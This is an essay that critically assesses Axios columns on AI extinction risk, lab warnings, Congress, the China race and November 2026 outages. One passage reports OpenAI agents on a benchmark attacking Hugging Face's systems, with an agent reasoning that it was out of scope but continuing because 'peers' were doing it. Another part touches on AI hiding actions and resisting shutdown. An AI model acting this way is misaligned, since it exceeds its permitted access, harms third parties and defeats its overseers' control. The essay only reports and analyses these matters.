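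Amodei and Elon Musk are the only heads of AI companies whose numbers appear in "What if they're right?" Sundar Pichai of Google called the risk "pretty high" but gave no figure, and the remaining estimate, 10 percent, is from the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power within a century was 5 percent. The average was 14.4 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. Many experts do say 10 percent or more, but the typical researcher in the survey gave a lower number. Hinton, who says 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

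In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Unlike Amodei, he specified both the event and the period. His estimate is still a guess, but it matches VandeHei and Allen's stronger wording more closely than Amodei's statement did.

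They also asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds. Airlines know their accident rates from many millions of flights, while a p(doom) of 10 percent isn't based on any such record. As Axios pointed out, people inside a lab can use the number simply as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Still, passengers would also refuse to board if the engineers said they didn't know the odds of a crash but feared they were one in ten.

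### Fear as a sales pitch

Most of these witnesses sell AI or made their careers by building it. A company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is the most powerful ever made. The company risks little by giving the warning, because nobody can prove it false, and it makes the company look responsible. The Next Web made this point about Altman's "sobering" interview with Axios. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before an expected stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or marketing.

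This objection can work even if AI's builders are sincere. Fortune (2026) described a 20,000-word essay by Amodei on AI's dangers as partly a marketing message without calling it insincere. People who think AI is enormously important are more likely to take jobs at AI labs, where they meet others who agree. VandeHei and Allen themselves describe Anthropic employees who spend nights and weekends talking with "similar AI obsessives". If ten such people give the same warning, they may all be repeating one argument, so it would be a mistake to count them as ten independent witnesses.

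The size of the danger can't make up for this, because high stakes are a good reason to check a claim but don't make it more likely to be true. Anthropic conceded something similar in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that almost everyone who has claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history "has been wrong, often laughably so".

In January 2025, VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would within weeks announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents". They gave the example of a user saying "Build me new payment software" and getting a working product. They warned that AI is full of hype and that investors have reason to exaggerate, but said that their sources considered this advance significant and that OpenAI staff were "jazzed and spooked".

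The next day Altman wrote on X that the hype was "out of control again". He said OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to cut their expectations by "100x", according to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. He was answering rumors on X and did not mention Axios. He had helped create the excitement by writing that same month that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, called the column "rather breathless". Tangermann, in *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a "PhD-Level" Human-Tier Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI had announced its partnership with Axios only the week before.

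In February, OpenAI released Deep Research, which OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes as an agent that does multi-step research on the web. It resembles one of the column's examples, a financial analysis drawn from thousands of sources, and an unnamed insider had told VandeHei and Allen about an "ability to do deep research". But it was nothing like an agent that builds payment software from one sentence. It ran on an early version of o3. That April, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half only half the time. The sources had seen something real, but the column made it sound like "a true replacement for human workers".

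### Early access, resignations and Hugging Face

In "The AI twilight zone" (September 10, 2026), VandeHei and Allen responded to the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, had quit and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 142 million views on X. VandeHei and Allen acknowledged that critics hear such warnings as "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". They replied that the labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead.

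This reply is fair but limited, as the super-agents column shows. The insiders knew what a new product could do a few weeks before everybody else could try it. Early access is a good reason to believe a lab about its next model, but a much weaker reason to believe it about the next decade, because nobody has been able to try superintelligence.

The same column contains a better answer, though VandeHei and Allen don't use it as one. They describe the labs as "in full panic" over public hostility to AI. Within two days of Coxon's post, even Senator Ted Cruz, a strong supporter of beating China in the AI race, had called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. A company planning a marketing campaign would hardly choose that result just before going public. Marketing could still be a motive in other cases, since a warning that alarms voters may still impress investors.

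The people who resigned are harder to accuse of selling anything. In June 2025 VandeHei and Allen cited Axios research showing that at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. They didn't name these people, so readers can't tell how many feared extinction and how many had other worries. Someone who gives up a well-paid job probably means what they say, although they may still own shares in the company. But resigning doesn't show that their fears are correct. Ten is also few for companies that employ many thousands, and some people who share the fear stay, as Hubinger has.

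Amodei is probably sincere too. In July 2025 he called it an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the whole industry, and said his father had died of an illness that became mostly curable within about four years (Fortune, 2025). That gives him a personal reason to want AI to speed up medicine. He is also more guarded than the columns that quote him. He admitted in the same interview that progress could stall (The Singju Post, 2025), and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he warned against thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way".

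Companies' actions are a better guide than their words. Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Pausing during a race costs money, which suggests that the company was worried. But on September 2 Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and the next day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

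The attack gave VandeHei and Allen evidence that didn't depend on AI executives' honesty. "AI creators race to understand their creations" (September 4, 2026) described how OpenAI agents working on a benchmark had instead attacked Hugging Face's systems. One agent noted in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Outside investigators later read this reasoning.

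VandeHei and Allen use the incident to argue that the companies can't fully control their models because they don't fully understand them. The incident supports the claim about control better than the claim about understanding. The agent had put its reason in plain English, and the quantity of material overwhelmed the investigators, forcing them to hand much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

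It was also a different danger from the one in "What if they're right?", where VandeHei and Allen imagined models acting on "what they calculate is their self-interest". They never explained where a model would get self-interest. The agent in this case didn't need self-interest to act as it did, because by its own account it was trying to get past a task it thought impossible.

That is a long way from extinction. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which came out before the attack, said that current systems couldn't make humanity lose control. To do that, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. Hubinger has said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. This admission is more persuasive than his 10 percent estimate, because he is in a position to know whether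 a plan exists, and a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to claim that it has one.

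## What the columns ask of Washington

VandeHei and Allen direct most of their appeals to officials, because a reader who decides that AI's builders may be right can't do much about it alone. They wanted better briefings for Congress in May 2025, and eighteen months later they wanted Congress to put every other subject aside.

### Congress and the race with China

In "A white-collar bloodbath" (May 28, 2025), VandeHei and Allen called most members of Congress "woefully uninformed" about AI and suggested a joint committee or more formal briefings for all lawmakers. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already held three briefings for the whole Senate and nine "AI Insight Forums" during the 2023–2024 Congress, but it still describes most members as clueless.

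Two weeks later, VandeHei and Allen wrote about a clause the House had added to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. They pointed out that neither Congress nor the AI companies knew how powerful AI would be in one year, let alone ten. Republicans dropped the clause that summer.

"Trump's America-First AI risk" (June 2, 2025) attributes the government's "scant interest" in regulating AI, and both parties' silence about jobs, to the fear that China would gain a decisive lead in AI. In the theory that VandeHei and Allen describe, such a lead would end America's economic and military dominance, and China already steals American technology, invests for the long term and lacks only the best chips. They mostly accept the theory but argue that Trump was competing badly, because his tariffs and insults were driving away Canada and Europe, whose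 markets America needed as a counterweight to China's.

VandeHei and Allen have difficulty arguing for restraint because, if losing to China would be a disaster, slowing down could be as dangerous as the technology. Vice President Vance made this point on a podcast they quoted in "What if they're right?", saying that if America pauses and China doesn't, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI that China controls. They replied only that the risk of extinction requires attention.

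### An unpopular technology

"AI's biggest threats" (February 24, 2026) is about the threats AI faces from voters. VandeHei and Allen wrote that if AI were a politician, it would be heading for a landslide defeat. In the polls they cited, 63 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and only 7 percent expected it to increase them. Seventy-seven percent were concerned that it could threaten humanity, and 79 percent didn't trust companies to use it responsibly.

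Allen had spent the weekend talking to governors of both parties, most of whom said voters found AI creepy. Indiana's Mike Braun, who is optimistic about AI in health care, said a bad first impression is "tough to fix". The column listed four sources of hostility: harm to children, lost jobs, AI's creepiness, and the land and electricity that data centers use.

These polls show that the unease is widespread but give little indication of how strong it is, because they count someone who is slightly concerned about humanity's survival the same as someone who can't sleep over it. VandeHei and Allen acknowledged that AI was not yet a top issue and that affordability and safety were dominating the midterm campaigns. By September they were writing that AI labs feared losing "full control of the politics" and that both parties were rushing to slow AI down before the election.

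### What leaders say in private

In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, published on November 22, VandeHei and Allen (2026) promised to share what leaders "say privately but won't say publicly". They had talked to more than 50 people in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, including some who wanted to speed AI up and some who wanted to shut it down. All of them expected cyberattacks on companies and critical infrastructure to be constant and highly disruptive for the next 18 months, until about May 2028. Even in the best case people described, Americans would sometimes lose access to their banks or to air travel for a day.

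Agreement among 50 people who disagree about almost everything else is stronger evidence than agreement among 50 allies, but VandeHei and Allen chose the 50 and named very few of them. The warning was also not very private. The column quotes an assessment by the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which was managing money on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack" within a year. It also quotes Horacio Rozanski, the head of Booz Allen, on the record. His company sells cybersecurity services to the government, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

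On the same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the public to expect more disruptions (Parks, 2026, *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*). But he was talking about upgrades that go wrong, and constant attacks would be much worse.

In "AI titans' biggest private fear" (July 24, 2026), VandeHei and Allen reported that almost every AI leader they asked in private named a killer pathogen as their biggest worry. A month earlier, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta had signed an open letter about AI and biological weapons.

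The column supports this fear with a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. Even with efforts to reduce the danger, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 percent each for AI's dangerous capabilities and for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without those efforts, the figures exceeded 20 percent. But the study defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A big enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so 12 percent is not the researchers' estimate for a pandemic. VandeHei and Allen also say that the pathogen "isn't a likely scenario".

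### From briefings to an emergency

VandeHei and Allen made modest requests in 2025. Besides briefings, they wanted the government and AI companies to be open about which jobs were at risk, and a debate about retraining and ways to share the wealth, including Amodei's token tax. Amodei himself hoped only to steer AI "10 degrees in a different direction", because he thought nobody could stop it.

"We've been warned" (April 29, 2026) has a more urgent tone but asks for almost nothing specific. VandeHei and Allen listed what they called six facts from the previous 60 days:

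- AI was the fastest-growing product category in history.
- Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public.
- The best coding models were "now building themselves".
- AI companies were disclosing less as their models grew more powerful.
- Resentment was growing, and Altman's home had come under attack twice in a week.
- Fear of what AI would replace had wiped $2 trillion off the value of software companies.

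They concluded that American society and government "aren't remotely ready".

The third fact is exaggerated. Its main evidence is a statement by Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, that AI was writing practically all of the company's code. Writing code doesn't include deciding what to build, and the same column reports that OpenAI hoped to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. Cherny also made his statement in late January, about three months before the column.

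The second fact is the strongest reason for a law. Anthropic withheld Mythos voluntarily, and VandeHei and Allen noted that other companies might not do the same.

In "When reality shouts" (November 24, 2026), VandeHei and Allen called for Congress to prioritize only AI in the short term. They wanted safety and cyber defense to come first, with companies helping government agencies and businesses secure their software. They also wanted leaders to discuss "the good, bad and ugly of AI" with the public nearly every day.

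VandeHei and Allen give a good argument for the second demand. They say most leading AI companies would gladly slow down a bit and accept real oversight if their rivals did too. If this is true of two labs, each would rather both slowed down than both raced, but neither wants to slow down alone and lose. Both will then race until somebody forces both to slow down. This is why VandeHei and Allen write that Trump's team or the leaders of Congress must "force them".

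An American law would not bind Chinese labs, but the column never mentions China. A column two days earlier mentioned it only as a source of hackers. In 2025, VandeHei and Allen had described the race with China as the reason Washington wouldn't act, so they should have explained why the race should no longer be an obstacle.

The columns also don't specify what Congress should pass. According to Axios, a mid-2026 draft bill would have required large developers to write risk-management plans before releasing new models and to report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his push for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. A member of Congress fully persuaded by "When reality shouts" still wouldn't know which of these very different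 policies to vote for.

### The November outages

VandeHei and Allen wrote on November 24 that AI's dangers had become "a *today* problem, if not a crisis", citing first the "near-daily glitches at airports or banks". Two days earlier, they had written that most of the month's malfunctions seemed to come from companies and the government trying to secure their systems against future attacks.

Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the official explanations for the Associated Press:

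| Organization | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 11 | A failure during a server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | November 13 | A malfunction in its network |
| JPMorgan Chase | November 16 | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| Apple | November 17 | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | November 17 | Security patches, after which some systems did not restart |

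The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft ruled out AI and AI agents as the cause of its own. Most of this was public before either column appeared. Grantham-Philips and colleagues had reported on November 19 that the administration saw "zero" sign of a connection or of hackers.

So the outages don't show that AI is out of control. Even the milder claim of November 22 goes further than the public evidence, since the NSA's outage is the only one in the table whose explanation involves security. Microsoft didn't say what its network fix was for. VandeHei and Allen may have known more from their sources, and they did qualify the claim with "appear".

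AI did play an indirect part in the NSA's trouble. In October it had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organizations hurried to repair them. Clayton said these repairs had caused the trouble. AI helped the defenders, and the damage came from rushed patching. This is a good reason to give agencies more money and staff for cyber defense, as VandeHei and Allen want, but it has little to do with models that their makers can't control.

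There was also one real attack, in which hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system. The news came out the same day as the column, and it was not clear who was responsible or whether they had used AI.

The column's other evidence is stronger but also slightly overstated. VandeHei and Allen cite "about two dozen researchers inside these companies" who say their AI is too powerful to release. Madison Mills's report, which led the same newsletter (Allen, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*), drew on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies. Mills found that many employees held this view, but did not say that every source did.

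The demand for candor holds up better. Asked about the outages, Trump said, "It's life. It's fine" (Taylor, 2026, *Trump’s D-team isn’t telling you the truth. So I’m going to*). Clayton's explanation of the NSA's failed patches was much closer to the candor VandeHei and Allen wanted.

### The case for speed

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, accused those asking for regulation of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September 2026, Sacks suggested that the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic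 as political ploy for major players*).

Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who co-chairs Trump's AI task force, made a more careful argument to Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. He said the technology changes so fast that rigid legislation could be obsolete immediately, and that the worst mistake would be to regulate as if knowledge were fixed. He added that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win".

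Together, these arguments make a serious case. Rules written for today's models may do nothing about tomorrow's, while the cost of complying with them falls hardest on small companies. Congress may take years to repair a bad law, and if China pulls ahead in the meantime, America may never catch up. Lowe Doescher (2026) took the same side in the Washington Examiner, in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*. VandeHei and Allen supply some evidence for Sacks, because companies that hoped to use regulation against smaller rivals would also "gladly" accept it, though companies that were really afraid would too.

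But the case is much stronger against a long pause than against most of what VandeHei and Allen want. Fixing the software of banks and power companies doesn't slow down an AI lab. A duty to report accidents doesn't depend on predicting what the next model will do. And the more hostile China is, the more America needs secure networks.

### Harms that are already here

Critics on the left have nearly the opposite complaint. After Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harm AI already does. She pointed to data centers and AI in war. She found the timing suspicious, since opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also noted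 that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

Her argument holds even if the executives believe what they say, because Congress can handle only so much at once. A senator who spends the month on superintelligence isn't spending it on polluted water or surveillance. The argument applies especially to "When reality shouts," because VandeHei and Allen ask Congress to make AI its only short-term priority and then put safety and cyber defense first. The column mentions data centers only as a reason people hate AI.

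"AI's biggest threats" has a similar weakness. It reports that 90 percent of women over 50 were concerned about the lack of national standards to protect children from AI, but it includes nothing about what AI has done to children. VandeHei and Allen treat that concern as a political problem for the AI industry, when a parent would want to know whether it is justified.

Still, attention to one danger doesn't always reduce attention to the other. Sanders has proposed both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence. A cyberattack that shut down a hospital or a water system would also count as a present harm, so Lennard's position on cyber defense could match the columns'. Her objection applies most strongly to the columns about extinction.

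### What the government has done

The administration began to change its policy in the spring of 2026. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, but his officials were now discussing government reviews of new models before release. Platformer, whose writer discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, attributed the change to Mythos's ability to find ways to break into software. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models.

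In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave classified briefings to House committee staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The briefings were a small version of what VandeHei and Allen had asked for the year before. House Democrats also set up their own AI commission, which Lieu told Axios was working toward a federal standard, though a one-party commission falls well short of a joint committee.

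On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) of Axios summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

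Kupor and other officials told Curi that audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law and can rival traditional oversight. Those consequences may make companies more careful about what they tell investors. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company could honestly tell them that a model is dangerous and keep building it.

Outside audits are a step toward the "verifiable safety standards" in "When reality shouts", but no one requires the companies to accept them. A promise to project optimism also falls short of the plain speech VandeHei and Allen wanted.

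None of these accounts credits the columns. VandeHei and Allen didn't claim credit either when Congress took notice in September. They wrote that Amodei and others had been giving them similar warnings for years, but that Coxon's post "struck a nerve" and stirred countless members of Congress to call for regulation. So many officials read Allen that the columns may have influenced them in ways nobody has reported. But "When reality shouts" can't have prompted the accord, which the companies had signed eight weeks earlier.
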